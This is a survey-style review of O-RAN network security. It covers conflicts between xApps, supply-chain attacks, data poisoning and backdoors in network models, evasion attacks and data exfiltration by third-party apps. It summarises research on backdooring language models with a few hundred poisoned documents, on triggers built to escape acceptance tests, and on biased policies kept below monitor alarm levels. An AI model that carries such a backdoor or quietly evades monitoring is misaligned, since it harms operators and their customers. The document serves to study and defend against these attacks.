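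Compared with no mitigation, giving priority to the handover optimiser reduced handovers by more than 7 percent. But the load balancer was then less able to relieve crowded cells, and the network blocked more calls. Giving priority to the load balancer cut blocked calls by more than 7 percent and raised user satisfaction by 0.7 percent, but increased handovers and failed connections. Setting a priority resolved the conflict between the xApps, but the operator still had to choose which results to let worsen. The simulation did not test the detection of implicit conflicts.

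*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested the checkpoint on real radio equipment, with one base station and three Samsung phones. Two xApps divided the spectrum between two slices every 10 seconds. The "fair" xApp always split it evenly. The "priority" xApp gave slice A a share halfway between an even split and slice A's proportion of the phones.

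With one phone on each slice, both xApps gave each slice a 50 percent share. When a third phone joined slice A, that slice had two-thirds of the phones, so the priority xApp raised the slice's share to about 58 percent while the fair xApp kept resetting it to 50. Even this small disagreement made speeds unstable. In one run, a phone's download speed swung between roughly 10 and 24 Mbps.

The team ran the test ten times with the checkpoint and ten times without it. When the two xApps conflicted, the checkpoint always rejected the fair xApp's command. The average standard deviation of download speed, a measure of how much it fluctuates, fell 78 percent with the checkpoint, from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbps. Average speed was about 6 percent higher with the checkpoint, but it varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance.

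The result shows that the checkpoint can stop an oscillation on real equipment. It is weaker evidence that the checkpoint can resolve a conflict when the operator needs both xApps, because the fair xApp had no influence once the third phone joined. Uninstalling the fair xApp then would probably have made the network just as stable. The test also covered only a direct conflict, the easiest type to detect.

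The checkpoint's main advantage is that it needs almost nothing from vendors. It reads the commands that xApps have to send anyway, regardless of how a model produced them. For the same reason, the checks for direct and indirect conflicts still work after a model update. The parameter groups describe how the radio network works, which doesn't change when a vendor retrains its xApp. The counts for implicit conflicts are less reliable after an update because they describe how the old version behaved.

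Blocking commands may mislead xApps that learn while running. Adamczyk and Kliks point out that when one xApp overwrites another's command, the xApp that sent the original command can learn the wrong effect for it. Similarly, if the checkpoint blocks a command without notifying the xApp, the xApp might learn that the action has no effect, even though the action never took place. The checkpoint also delays every command slightly. For conflicts between neighbouring RICs, Adamczyk and Kliks suggest that the RICs share their active commands through the non-real-time RIC, but they did not test this.

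### Finding a compromise

A priority rule applies the setting that one xApp requests, even when a setting between the two requests would serve both goals reasonably well. In *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) compare priority rules with their earlier method, QoS-Aware Conflict Mitigation (QACM), where QoS means quality of service.

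In QACM, the operator sets a required level for each performance indicator, such as a minimum throughput. The software predicts how the indicators would respond to different values of the disputed parameter. It then picks a value that meets all the requirements or, if none does, the one that comes closest.

To balance the xApps' goals, QACM uses ideas from game theory, including Nash's social welfare function, which multiplies the parties' benefits together. Suppose one power level scores 0.9 for energy saving and 0.1 for handovers, while another scores 0.6 for both. The products are 0.09 and 0.36, so the function favors the second power level. A setting that gives any xApp almost no benefit tends to have a low product.

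Detection begins when an indicator covered by a service agreement falls below its threshold. The software looks up which parameter changed recently and which xApp changed it, then applies four rules:

- If that xApp is also the one responsible for the indicator, there is no conflict.
- If another xApp is responsible for the indicator and both control the parameter, the conflict is direct.
- If the parameter belongs to the group known to affect the indicator, the conflict is indirect.
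- In all other cases, the conflict is implicit.

These rules take less than half a millisecond to apply and are easy for an engineer to follow. The last rule is too broad, though. If a crowd at a stadium lowers throughput just after an xApp makes an unrelated change, the software will report an implicit conflict. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz report 100 percent accuracy, but they tested artificial xApps whose links to parameters and indicators they had defined themselves.

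A simulation with four base stations and 100 users, repeated 500 times, tested the ways of resolving conflicts. An energy-saving xApp set transmit power to 3 dBm (2 milliwatts), and a handover xApp then asked for 50 dBm (100 watts). QACM was compared with two priority rules, a rule that reset power to its default of 30 dBm (1 watt), and no mitigation, in which the latest request took effect.

QACM did best on all three measures. Energy efficiency was 90 to 100 percent higher with QACM than under either priority rule. QACM beat even the rule that always favoured the energy saver because the simulation measured efficiency in bits delivered per joule, and little data gets through at very low power. Compared with no mitigation, QACM also reduced link failures by about 17 percent and handovers by 2.2 percent. Simply choosing a setting between the two requests was not enough, since the default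 setting lay between them and produced the most link failures.

QACM can find a good compromise only if it accurately predicts how the network will respond to settings it hasn't tried. This is its weak point, because real networks are much harder to predict than a four-station simulation. Wadud and colleagues say the method needs better prediction models and tests in real deployments. Their experiment also covered only one direct conflict, with unusually extreme requests.

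QACM needs more information than a priority rule does, because the operator has to know which parameters an xApp controls and which indicators it aims to improve. A vendor can usually disclose this without revealing its model. Updating the model has a limited effect on the accuracy of QACM's predictions, because they estimate how the network responds to a setting, not why the xApp requested it. The predictions can still be wrong if the retrained xApp starts changing other settings that affect the same indicators.

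### Learning to recognise conflicts

Someone has to keep the maps of applications, parameters and indicators up to date, and checking them takes longer as the network grows. In their 2026 work on AI-powered conflict management, Wadud and colleagues calculate that checking a log of a million entries would take around 100 million operations with 20 xApps and five failing indicators per entry. They trained neural networks to classify conflicts instead.

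One model was a graph neural network, which learns from the links between xApps, parameters and indicators. Another was a Bi-LSTM, which learns from sequences of events. A third was a version of the graph network trained with SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of the rarer conflict types to the training data.

The team wrote a generator called GenC to get labelled training data. GenC creates between 5 and 50 imaginary xApps, changes their parameters over a million time steps and calculates the effect on performance indicators with a simple bell-shaped formula. A rule-based program then labels each entry as a direct, indirect or implicit conflict, or as no conflict.

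High accuracy means little here because conflicts were so rare. In the medium-difficulty data, only 5 to 7 percent of entries were conflicts, so a program that always answered "no conflict" would have been right at least 93 percent of the time. The basic graph network was 97.0 percent accurate with 10 xApps, but its macro-averaged F1 score, which gives rare types of conflict as much weight as common cases, was only 66.6 percent. With the extra examples, the F1 score rose to 99.8 percent.

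The team also simulated 13 cells and 117 users in central Dublin, with an energy saver and a handover optimiser that both controlled transmit power. The neural networks classified a conflict in about 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.41 milliseconds for the rules. Two of the networks matched the rules' answers every time, and the basic graph network did so 99 percent of the time. This test contained only direct conflicts and no-conflict cases.

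In both tests, "accuracy" means agreement with the rules that produced the labels. The networks learned to imitate the rules faster, and if the rules misclassify a conflict, the networks will learn the same mistake. The experiments give no evidence that the networks can find a dependence that engineers have missed, which is what an operator would most want from machine learning here.

The speed gain hardly matters at this scale either. The rules already finish well within 10 milliseconds, the fast end of the near-real-time RIC's range. In a demonstration from the Dublin simulation, the system waited until throughput had been too low for 10 seconds before classifying the conflict and handing it to QACM, which restored both throughput and energy efficiency. Saving a third of a millisecond after that wait makes no difference to users. Wadud and colleagues also propose models that would warn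 of a conflict before performance drops. Those could help much more, but the experiments covered only the classification step.

Learned classification needs no access to vendors' models, though it relies on the same information about parameters and indicators as the rules. It copes less well with updates, because a retrained xApp may produce patterns the classifier has never seen and a new xApp changes the graph. In the proposed design, the non-real-time RIC collects fresh data, retrains the classifier after a set time or when behaviour drifts, and sends the new version to the near-real-time RIC once it passes checks. The operator can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

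Until the retraining finishes, the classifier may be out of date. The fresh data also needs labels, and if these come from the rules, the operator still has to maintain the rules. The team tested at most 50 xApps and notes that generating the data and training the graph network become resource-intensive beyond that number.

### What the O-RAN ALLIANCE has published

The O-RAN ALLIANCE issues technical specifications, which contain binding requirements for products that claim to comply, and technical reports, which study a problem and recommend how to address it. Its specification for the near-real-time RIC includes a conflict mitigation component. According to Adamczyk and Kliks, the 2022 version defined no method for detecting or resolving conflicts. Work since then has produced three main documents, all of them studies as of July 2026.

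The first, *Conflict Mitigation*, appeared in October 2024. It covers only conflicts between commands that xApps on a near-real-time RIC send over the E2 interface. The O-RAN Alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) describes it as an evaluation of possible solutions, with recommendations for later binding work. Wadud and colleagues say that the alliance's reports on the subject deliberately don't prescribe a machine-learning algorithm or a way to evaluate one.

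A study of conflicts between A1 policies followed in July 2025. These policies can contradict each other before any xApp has acted, and the O-RAN Alliance's *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* (2025) says the study covers how to detect and avoid such contradictions. Version 2, from July 2026, examines how this work relates to conflicts that arise over R1 and which existing specifications might need to change.

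A separate report, *R1 Services Conflict Management*, deals with the R1 conflicts, and its first version also came out in July 2026. It covers detection, arbitration and mitigation, according to the O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026). Wadud and colleagues describe an earlier draft that let the platform accept one of two conflicting requests, reject both, postpone a decision or notify the applications. The operator would set the rules for choosing, for example by ranking performance indicators.

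Without a binding method, two RIC platforms can both comply with O-RAN's specifications and resolve the same conflict differently. One operator's platform may accept an xApp's commands while another's blocks them, so the xApp's vendor may have to test it on both. A binding specification could also require vendors to declare which indicators their applications are designed to improve. QACM and the learned classifiers need that information, which an operator may for now have to negotiate for with each vendor.

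## How does a harmful or faulty third-party model get into a network?

Methods such as PACIFISTA and QACM deal with applications that work as their vendors intended. An application can also be harmful on its own, because somebody tampered with it or because the vendor or operator made a mistake. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) divides an application's life into six stages and lists typical attacks at each. The list is based on analysis rather than recorded incidents, so it shows where attacks are possible but not how common they are.

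### From the vendor's build system to the operator's network

An honest company can ship a harmful product if its build process is compromised. Suppose a small company sells an energy-saving xApp, which it builds from its own code and trained model plus software libraries from elsewhere. An attacker who gets into the build server can add code that isn't in the company's source files, so reviewing the source won't reveal it. The build tool may also fetch a malicious library that has the same name as one of the company's internal libraries.

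Next, the company signs the package with a secret key. Someone who steals the key can sign a different package in the company's name. A signature also doesn't protect against tampering that happened before signing. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers inserted malicious code before the build, and the signature then made the compromised software look legitimate.

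The company then publishes the xApp in a registry, where operators download it. An attacker with access to the registry can swap the package or present an old version with a known security hole as the latest one. A signature check should catch the swapped package but not the old version, because its signature is still valid.

Onboarding is the operator's main chance to refuse the xApp. The operator checks the package, gives the xApp an identity and decides what it may read and change. Chiu describes an insider who uses the onboarding tools to grant excessive permissions, and a hurried engineer could do the same by accident. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group has proposed that a trusted outside company test each xApp before the SMO accepts it. But according to *Zero-Trust Strategies*, the proposal is not yet part of the standards and doesn't include a method for checking an xApp's behaviour.

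Once the xApp is running, it can misuse its permissions, leak data or overload the RIC. Updating is the last stage, and it reopens the earlier routes into the network. An attacker can tamper with a new release or force a rollback to a vulnerable one, and an operator that spent weeks testing the first version may test later ones much less carefully.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Chiu points out that these checks need to cover an application's model as well as its code. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An engineer can read a program and work out what each line is for, but there is no reliable way to do this with the weights of a neural network.

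An attacker can change the weights indirectly by poisoning the training data, which means altering it or adding false examples. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes two other routes: changing the model's files and corrupting the process that updates a shared model. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues) also studies backdoors that an attacker adds after training. A badly poisoned model may perform poorly, which tests are likely to reveal, but a model with a backdoor performs well until its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

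Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues tested this on the Colosseum emulator in *How to Poison an xApp* (2025). They used 73 hours of recordings from seven base stations to train an xApp that divides 50 blocks of spectrum among three slices. They intended the trigger to make the xApp cut the broadband slice to 3 blocks, the smallest share in the data. Someone could use such a backdoor to degrade service for a competitor's customers.

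The team tried two published attack methods, aiming to poison between 0.5 and 25 percent of the training observations, depending on the run. One method succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in every configuration, but the other succeeded about 90 percent of the time in its best configuration. When the team ran poisoned xApps on a live emulated network, users' throughput fell by an average of 87 percent.

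Lacava and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest vendor would, and could also insert the trigger into the xApp's live measurements. They thought an attacker who could alter only the data was much less realistic in O-RAN, where vendors have to train models offline before deployment.

An honest vendor's model can also pick up a backdoor from another company's controller. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) trained software agents against an opponent supplied by an attacker. The opponent made only legal moves and had no access to the victim's data, rewards or code. Occasionally it made a particular sequence of moves, then deliberately played badly if the victim responded as the attacker wanted. The victim learned that this response earned higher rewards. With this trigger sequence in 3 percent of the training data,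 the backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time at its peak, and the victim's rewards fell by 80 percent.

This result comes from competitive games rather than phone networks, but it raises a concern about training xApps together to prevent conflicts, because joint training lets each vendor's controller influence what the others learn.

One possible defence is to clean the measurements before they reach the xApp. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) does this without access to the model's weights. Its method relies on network measurements that tend to change together. When the signal weakens, for example, speed usually drops and errors increase. The method uses a few clean test runs to identify which combinations of changes are normal, then filters each input to keep only the part that fits them.

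Let Δ be the change that a trigger makes to the input, and Δ⊥ the part of that change outside the normal combinations. The share that the filter can remove is

η = ‖Δ⊥‖ / ‖Δ‖

where the double bars denote the size of a change. If η is 1, the filter removes the whole trigger. If η is 0, the trigger passes through untouched.

When η was 1, the filter fully restored performance against four types of backdoor, but the team had built those triggers to meet the filter's main assumption. When the triggers changed the same measurements that the xApp relied on, the filter recovered at most 22 percent of the lost performance for three of the four types. A neural network that had learned to reconstruct normal inputs recovered at least 94 percent for all four. An attacker who knew about that network might be able to design a trigger that gets past it too.

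### Language models with unknown training data

The maker of a small xApp model can know what data went into it. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) warns that the training data for language models is often unknown and often includes text from the public internet. An operator that buys an rApp built on another company's language model may therefore be relying on data that neither it nor the rApp's vendor has seen.

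Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few malicious documents can affect a model even when they are mixed into a huge amount of text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

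Poisoning 100 documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That was 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not prevent the backdoor.

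The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The fine-tuned models still behaved normally without the trigger. This could matter even to operators that trust the original model, because a vendor adapting it to telecom work may train it on manuals, fault reports and logs from many companies.

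Producing gibberish is much simpler than issuing a plausible but harmful A1 policy. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, or whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies normally apply before release. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor in some of their experiments. The study is good evidence that a large dataset doesn't protect a model by diluting the poisoned documents, but it doesn't show that anyone could take over a network agent with 250 of them.

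### Models trained on somebody else's network

A model can fail just as badly without tampering. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use. According to *One task to rule them all* (2025), a study of software that classifies network traffic, some shift exists between any two independently collected datasets. An operator that buys a ready-made model will therefore always face some shift, and needs to find out how much it affects the model.

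*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) describes three common cases in which a model may fail: on cells it hasn't seen, on another frequency band, or on another operator's network. Operators can differ in equipment, settings, customers and how they measure performance. For example, an energy-saving model trained in a business district may learn that traffic disappears after seven in the evening. In a seaside resort, it could switch off cells just as people leave the beach and start using their phones.

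The drop in performance can be large. *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (2026) tested learned detectors for jamming (deliberate radio interference). Under familiar conditions, their F1 score was about 0.98, where 1 means no missed jamming and no false alarms. On a recording with jamming bursts that varied from 10 to 30 seconds, detectors trained in a single environment scored about 0.45 and caught only about 29 percent of the jamming.

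Training on recordings from several environments brought the score back to about 0.98, but only because the recordings included similar bursts. A vendor would have had to anticipate the bursts or get recordings from an operator that had already experienced them.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) notes that the vendors that train these models may lack access to field data, which limits how realistically they can test or retrain them. Simulation is an imperfect substitute. *A 3GPP-Compliant Benchmark Dataset for RIS-Aided Beyond 5G Networks* (2026), which covers surfaces that reflect radio signals in controllable ways, found that every model tested performed worse when the data differed from its training data. The drop was especially large when models moved from simulated data to real measurements, and more complex models weren't necessarily more robust.

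Even a model that suits a network at first may stop suiting it when the network changes. *RANPilot* (2026) tested a pretrained model after changes to a network's layout, such as adding a radio unit, which created handovers that were not in the model's training data. Most of the traffic data stayed much the same, but a notable part changed, and the model's performance dropped sharply. To retrain the model, the operator would first need to collect enough data from the new layout, and the model would be unreliable in the meantime.

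Adapting a model to each network doesn't always work well either. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) warns of "negative transfer", in which training from one place makes a model perform worse in another because the two are too different. An operator could instead train a separate model for each cell, but would then have to maintain thousands of models for every function it automates.

### Wrong goals, thresholds and permissions

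A model can also do exactly what its maker asked and still serve the operator badly. Lacava and colleagues designed their controller to maximise the sum, across all slices, of the share of requested spectrum each slice received. That goal is reasonable for an experiment, but it doesn't account for how important each slice is.

Suppose an emergency-services slice requests 40 blocks and a smart-meter slice requests 20, but only 50 are available. Each block for the meters adds 1/20 to the score, while each block for the emergency services adds only 1/40. The controller gets the highest score by giving the meters all 20 blocks and leaving the emergency services 10 short. The operator could correct this by giving the emergency slice more weight, provided it knows what the vendor's controller maximises.

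Thresholds can cause similar trouble. Suppose an energy saver switches a cell off when its load falls below 10 percent. If the vendor chose that figure using 15-minute averages but the operator's base stations report one-minute averages, the energy saver will switch off cells during brief lulls when they should have stayed on.

Mistakes like these are one kind of misconfiguration. *Misconfiguration in O-RAN* (2024) lists 33 examples: 15 concern integration and operation, 10 software-defined and virtualised networks, and 8 AI. The integration and operation examples include default accounts and privileges that nobody disabled, xApps with access to more data than they need, and A1 policies that demand more resources than the network has.

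AI-related misconfigurations include collecting data at the wrong level of detail. If measurements are too coarse, a model can miss important events, and if they are too fine, they can saturate the E2 interface. Engineers can also put a model in the wrong part of the network, so that its decisions arrive too late. According to the study, most misconfiguration comes from human error, including deliberate shortcuts during busy periods.

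The list doesn't show how often each mistake happens in Open RAN, but the study cites a report by the security company Positive Technologies that attributed one in three successful attacks on 4G networks to faulty equipment configuration. That figure is older and covers a different kind of network, but it suggests that setup errors deserve at least as much attention as sophisticated backdoors.

More recent work on language-model agents describes the same permissions problem. Ericsson warns against giving agents general-purpose tools when they need only a few functions. For example, an agent that summarises alarms doesn't need a tool that can also change a base station's settings.

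### Why acceptance tests miss rare behaviour

Operators test software before they deploy it. In Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, the company and the US operator AT&T describe a process in which the vendor tests the product and scans it for vulnerabilities, and the operator then runs its own scans. Anything the operator finds should already be in the vendor's release notes. These scans look for flaws in software, so they may miss a backdoor in a model's weights, which needn't involve any faulty code. The document describes AI security as in an early phase and attacks such as poisoning as difficult to detect.

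To find a backdoor or a rare fault, the operator has to run the model and watch what it does. If harmful behaviour appears in a fraction p of cases and the operator runs n independent random tests, the chance of missing it every time is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A run of 10,000 tests has about a 37 percent chance of missing behaviour that appears in one case in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 tests, which the operator would have to repeat after every update to the model.

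An xApp that acts every 250 milliseconds makes 10,000 decisions in about 42 minutes, so even if the behaviour occurs in only one case in 10,000, it could occur about 35 times a day. The formula also overstates how much evidence testing provides. Network conditions change little from one moment to the next, so 10,000 consecutive measurements provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent tests.

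A trigger that never appears in the test data is more effective than a rare one, because the operator will miss it however many tests they run on that data. Lacava and colleagues built one such trigger from two measurements, the number of connected phones and their spare transmit power. Both values were within the normal range, but neither occurred in the recordings, so replaying all 35.5 million observations would not have activated the backdoor.

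A careful tester might notice the missing values and try them, but could not try every combination. The xApp in the study by Uddin and colleagues reads eight measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, a number with 49 digits.

Acceptance tests are much better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate tampering, especially if the operator tests with traffic recorded on its own network. A model that fails on that operator's ordinary evening traffic will probably fail the test too. Ericsson's work on trustworthy AI also recommends checking that a model's output stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, and moves in the expected direction after changes that should. For example, a tester could add users to a slice and check that the controller doesn't take spectrum away from it.

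*Zero-Trust Strategies* suggests that vendors also supply benchmark data and describe their training data. This would help an operator see whether a model was trained on data from a network like its own, but it would do little to expose a dishonest vendor, who could leave the trigger out of the benchmark.

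## What can a harmful application do once it is running?

Once an application has passed the operator's tests, the damage it can do depends mostly on its permissions. An rApp that is allowed to write A1 policies can change how the network treats particular customers. One that is only allowed to read network data can still collect information about them. An application that can alter the measurements other applications use can do harm through another vendor's controller without sending any commands to the base stations itself.

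### Five adversaries and four threats

Riggio divides the possible sources of harm from third-party rApps into five kinds of adversary:

- a vendor that builds a harmful rApp on purpose
- an attacker who has compromised an honest vendor's build system
- a harmless rApp that has more access than its job requires
- an attacker who breaks in through the software environment in which the rApps run
- an attacker who gains control of the platform's management functions

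The over-privileged rApp is on the list because it collects data it does not need, and anyone who later takes control of it can read that data.

If a vendor is malicious or a build system is compromised, the platform's checks can all work correctly without stopping a harmful rApp, because the rApp has a valid identity and sends only requests it has permission to send.

Riggio also lists four threats: a supply chain that brings a harmful rApp into the network, manipulation of A1 policies, removal of data from the network, and movement from one rApp to its neighbours. Movement between rApps is possible because competing vendors' products run on one platform, and O-RAN's specifications largely leave the platform's maker to decide how strictly to separate them. An intruder who gets from one rApp into the platform could control all the A1 policies it sends.

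### A slice that slowly gets worse

Riggio illustrates policy manipulation with a hypothetical mid-sized operator that has a citywide O-RAN network. The operator buys an rApp that divides capacity between its business and consumer slices. The vendor has a good record, but an attacker compromised its build system several months earlier and added hidden code. The operator checks the package's description and runs basic functional tests. The rApp passes because the hidden code stays inactive until some time after deployment, then runs only under certain traffic conditions.

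Once active, the code makes the rApp favour consumer traffic slightly over the operator's most profitable business slice. Each policy the rApp issues could be a reasonable response to the traffic at that moment, and the xApps carry it out because they cannot judge why the rApp issued it. The small changes add up over several weeks, until business customers notice slower speeds and longer delays at peak hours. The operator's staff attribute this to seasonal growth in demand and start planning extra capacity. They have no reason to call the security team, since the base stations, the near-real-time RIC and the xApps are working properly.

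The open-source platform that Riggio examined doesn't stop these policies because it checks only that a policy has the required fields and that each value is within its permitted range. A policy that changes a slice's priority value from 8 to 6 and cuts its guaranteed download rate by 25 percent can pass. The platform doesn't compare the policy with the rApp's earlier ones or with current traffic.

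Riggio argues that the harm could also reinforce itself, because the non-real-time RIC uses the network's past performance to improve later policies. Suppose a business slice needs 20 blocks of spectrum and the rApp limits it to 15. The slice can't carry more than 15 blocks' worth of traffic, so a model trained on that traffic may learn that 15 blocks are enough. The model could then keep giving the slice too little spectrum even after the operator has removed the rApp.

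The scenario is an illustration, but Riggio did test one part of it, the claim that small biases are hard to notice. The test ran on an open-source non-real-time RIC, with emulated traffic based on real 4G measurements. One rApp balanced load honestly, and another biased its policies by up to 20 percent of each setting's range. Riggio compared the two using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In its simplest form it is

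D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P(x) is how often the suspect rApp chooses the value x and Q(x) is how often the honest one does. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. Riggio averaged it over five policy settings and set the alarm at 0.10, a level that honest policies exceeded less than 1 percent of the time.

With a bias of 5 percent, the score stayed below 0.05, so it raised no alarm. A bias of 10 percent scored 0.09 over 50 policies, just under the alarm level, but 0.31 over 200 policies. Biases of 15 percent or more scored above 0.5 regardless of the number of policies.

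Riggio concludes that a bias below about 12 percent is practically undetectable, but the 10 percent result contradicts this. At one policy per second, 200 policies take just over three minutes, so an operator with a suitable monitor could catch that bias long before it had done weeks of harm. A 5 percent bias might go undetected, but the test didn't measure how much it would hurt customers. So nobody has shown that a bias can be both small enough to go unnoticed and large enough to ruin a business slice.

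Detection would also be harder in practice than in this test. Riggio could compare the suspect rApp with an honest one, while an operator would probably have only the suspect rApp's own past behaviour for comparison. An honest rApp's policies would also have changed if demand had grown over the same weeks.

### Working out where people go

In Riggio's other scenario, a national operator runs twelve rApps from eight vendors. Its engineers, short of time, give an energy-saving rApp access to load figures and handover records from the whole country. Six months later, an outside attacker breaks into that rApp through a flaw in the software meant to isolate it. The attacker copies data the platform already delivers to the rApp every minute, so no extra requests raise suspicion. Over several months, the attacker combines this data with commercial records of people's movements and works out where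 selected individuals have been.

To measure this risk, Riggio gave an rApp three levels of access during a 24-hour emulation and repeated the test ten times. The minimal level covered only the load on each cell. The moderate level added handover records, and the broad level covered all available measurements, including summaries of users' behaviour. The rApp had to reconstruct a "mobility signature" with a similarity score of at least 0.85 to the true one.

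This took an average of 14.3 hours with moderate access and 4.7 hours with broad access, and it never happened with minimal access. Riggio takes these results as evidence that a malicious rApp with broad access could rebuild users' movement profiles within a single working shift.

The test doesn't support such a strong claim. The signature is a table of handover success rates for each cell in each hour of the day. Because it describes cells, it can't distinguish between two people who passed through the same ones. The result for minimal access follows from the design, because that level left out handover success rates and Riggio therefore treated reconstruction as impossible. It is also unclear why broad access was three times faster than moderate access, when both included the handover data that make up the signature.

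The similarity score may also be too easy to pass. Riggio used cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose handovers succeed 99 percent of the time in one cell and 90 percent in another. If the attacker swaps the two rates, the guess still has a similarity above 0.99 to the true values. Riggio rescaled the rates first, which may reduce this problem. After 4.7 hours, though, the rApp had seen less than a fifth of the day and had to estimate the rest.

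This experiment measures how quickly an rApp can learn the network's daily pattern, which is much less sensitive than a person's location history. Detailed handover records for individual phones would still be a privacy risk, because they would reveal a great deal about the phones' owners, and an energy-saving rApp has little need for them.

### Misleading another vendor's model

An application may be able to do harm even if it cannot control the base stations. Applications on a RIC often read measurements from a shared database. An application that can also write to this database can feed false measurements to the others.

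*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could achieve this way without knowing how the target model works. It assumed that the attacker's application could read the target's inputs and decisions and could alter the inputs. An operator might grant this access by mistake, for example by giving an application permission to write data that it only needs to read. The attacker trains a model to imitate the target, using the recorded inputs and decisions, and then uses the imitation to find small changes to the inputs that are likely to cause wrong decisions.

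One target was an xApp that detects jamming from images of the radio signal. The team ran it on a small 4G/5G network with real radio transmissions and a jammer. The xApp remained more than 99 percent accurate under the smallest changes they tested, but under the largest, one version of the attack reduced its accuracy to 37 percent, worse than guessing between "jamming" and "no jamming". The xApp then failed to signal the base station to adapt its transmissions to the interference, so speeds fell and errors increased. The team graphs these losses but gives no averages.

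The near-real-time RIC's speed gave some protection. With the two imitation models the team timed, the attacker needed between 1.4 and 4 seconds to calculate a separate change for each image, so most images reached the xApp unaltered. But the attacker could avoid this delay by preparing a single change in advance and applying it to every image.

The other target was an rApp that saves power by switching off cells. The team trained it on 40 days of load data from a real city and tested it on an emulated network. Three large coverage cells each overlapped with two smaller capacity cells, which handled extra traffic. With the largest changes to the load data, the most effective imitation made the rApp choose wrongly 90 percent of the time and make the exact choice the attacker wanted 69 percent of the time. With changes a fifth as large, these rates fell to about 25 and 15 percent.

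In one run, the attack switched off two of the six capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the coverage cell above them, which became overloaded, and download speeds dropped suddenly. An operator investigating the drop would find that the power-saving rApp had sent the shutdown command, although its vendor had done nothing wrong.

Gajjar and colleagues also tested two common defences. Defensive distillation, which retrains a model so that its decisions change less abruptly, barely helped. Adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data, worked better, but larger changes to the inputs still defeated it. This is discouraging because the team had created the altered training inputs with the same imitation model the attacker used, which favoured the defence. However, larger changes should be easier to notice, and the study didn't test any software that looks for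 them.

### Shutting down a detector

False data can also disable the software that watches for attacks. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that read the messages phones exchange with the network when they connect. The study assumed a malicious xApp that could read and write the shared database, and had it replace a few letters in some messages with identical-looking letters from other alphabets.

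The data came from four real phones and the Colosseum emulator. It contained 1,016 messages, including 20 attacks, 17 of which the team had added. The team altered five messages, two of them attacks, and tested ten versions of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data and flags anything it reconstructs badly as suspicious. Most versions had scored above 0.75 on F1 with the unaltered data, but all ten crashed at the first altered message.

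The team then tried a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without extra training. It processed each message in 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, well within the near-real-time RIC's one-second limit. But its F1 score was only between 0.09 and 0.32, so it missed many attacks, raised many false alarms, or both.

These results seem to give an operator little reason to choose the language model, which Dayaratne and colleagues present as the more robust approach. The autoencoders crashed because their software couldn't encode an unfamiliar character, and a programmer could fix that in an afternoon. The team objects that a repaired detector might skip the altered messages, but it could equally raise an alarm, since a legitimate phone should not send a standard message name with a letter from the wrong alphabet. A crash is also easy to notice if somebody is monitoring the detector.

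The two studies disagree about how easily an xApp could get the access they assume. Dayaratne and colleagues cite findings that O-RAN's databases lack robust checks on who may use them. Gajjar and colleagues point to a requirement that the near-real-time RIC authenticate xApps before they use the shared database, and consider careless permissions the main danger. Both may be right, because verifying an xApp's identity achieves little if the xApp then gets permission to change everything. If an operator let each application write only to its own data, both attacks would fail in the form the teams tested.

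### A cell that exaggerates its service

Restricting access to the database doesn't help if the measurements are false when they arrive. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) considers a network in which different companies operate different cells and are paid for the users they serve. One company's cell sends false performance figures to attract more users. The attacker controls only that cell's reports and knows the method the network uses to steer traffic.

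The method relies on several xApps. One finds users with poor service, another predicts how well each neighbouring cell would serve them, and a third decides whether to move them. The xApps and the platform work as designed, but the false figures make the second xApp predict better service from the attacker's cell than users would get.

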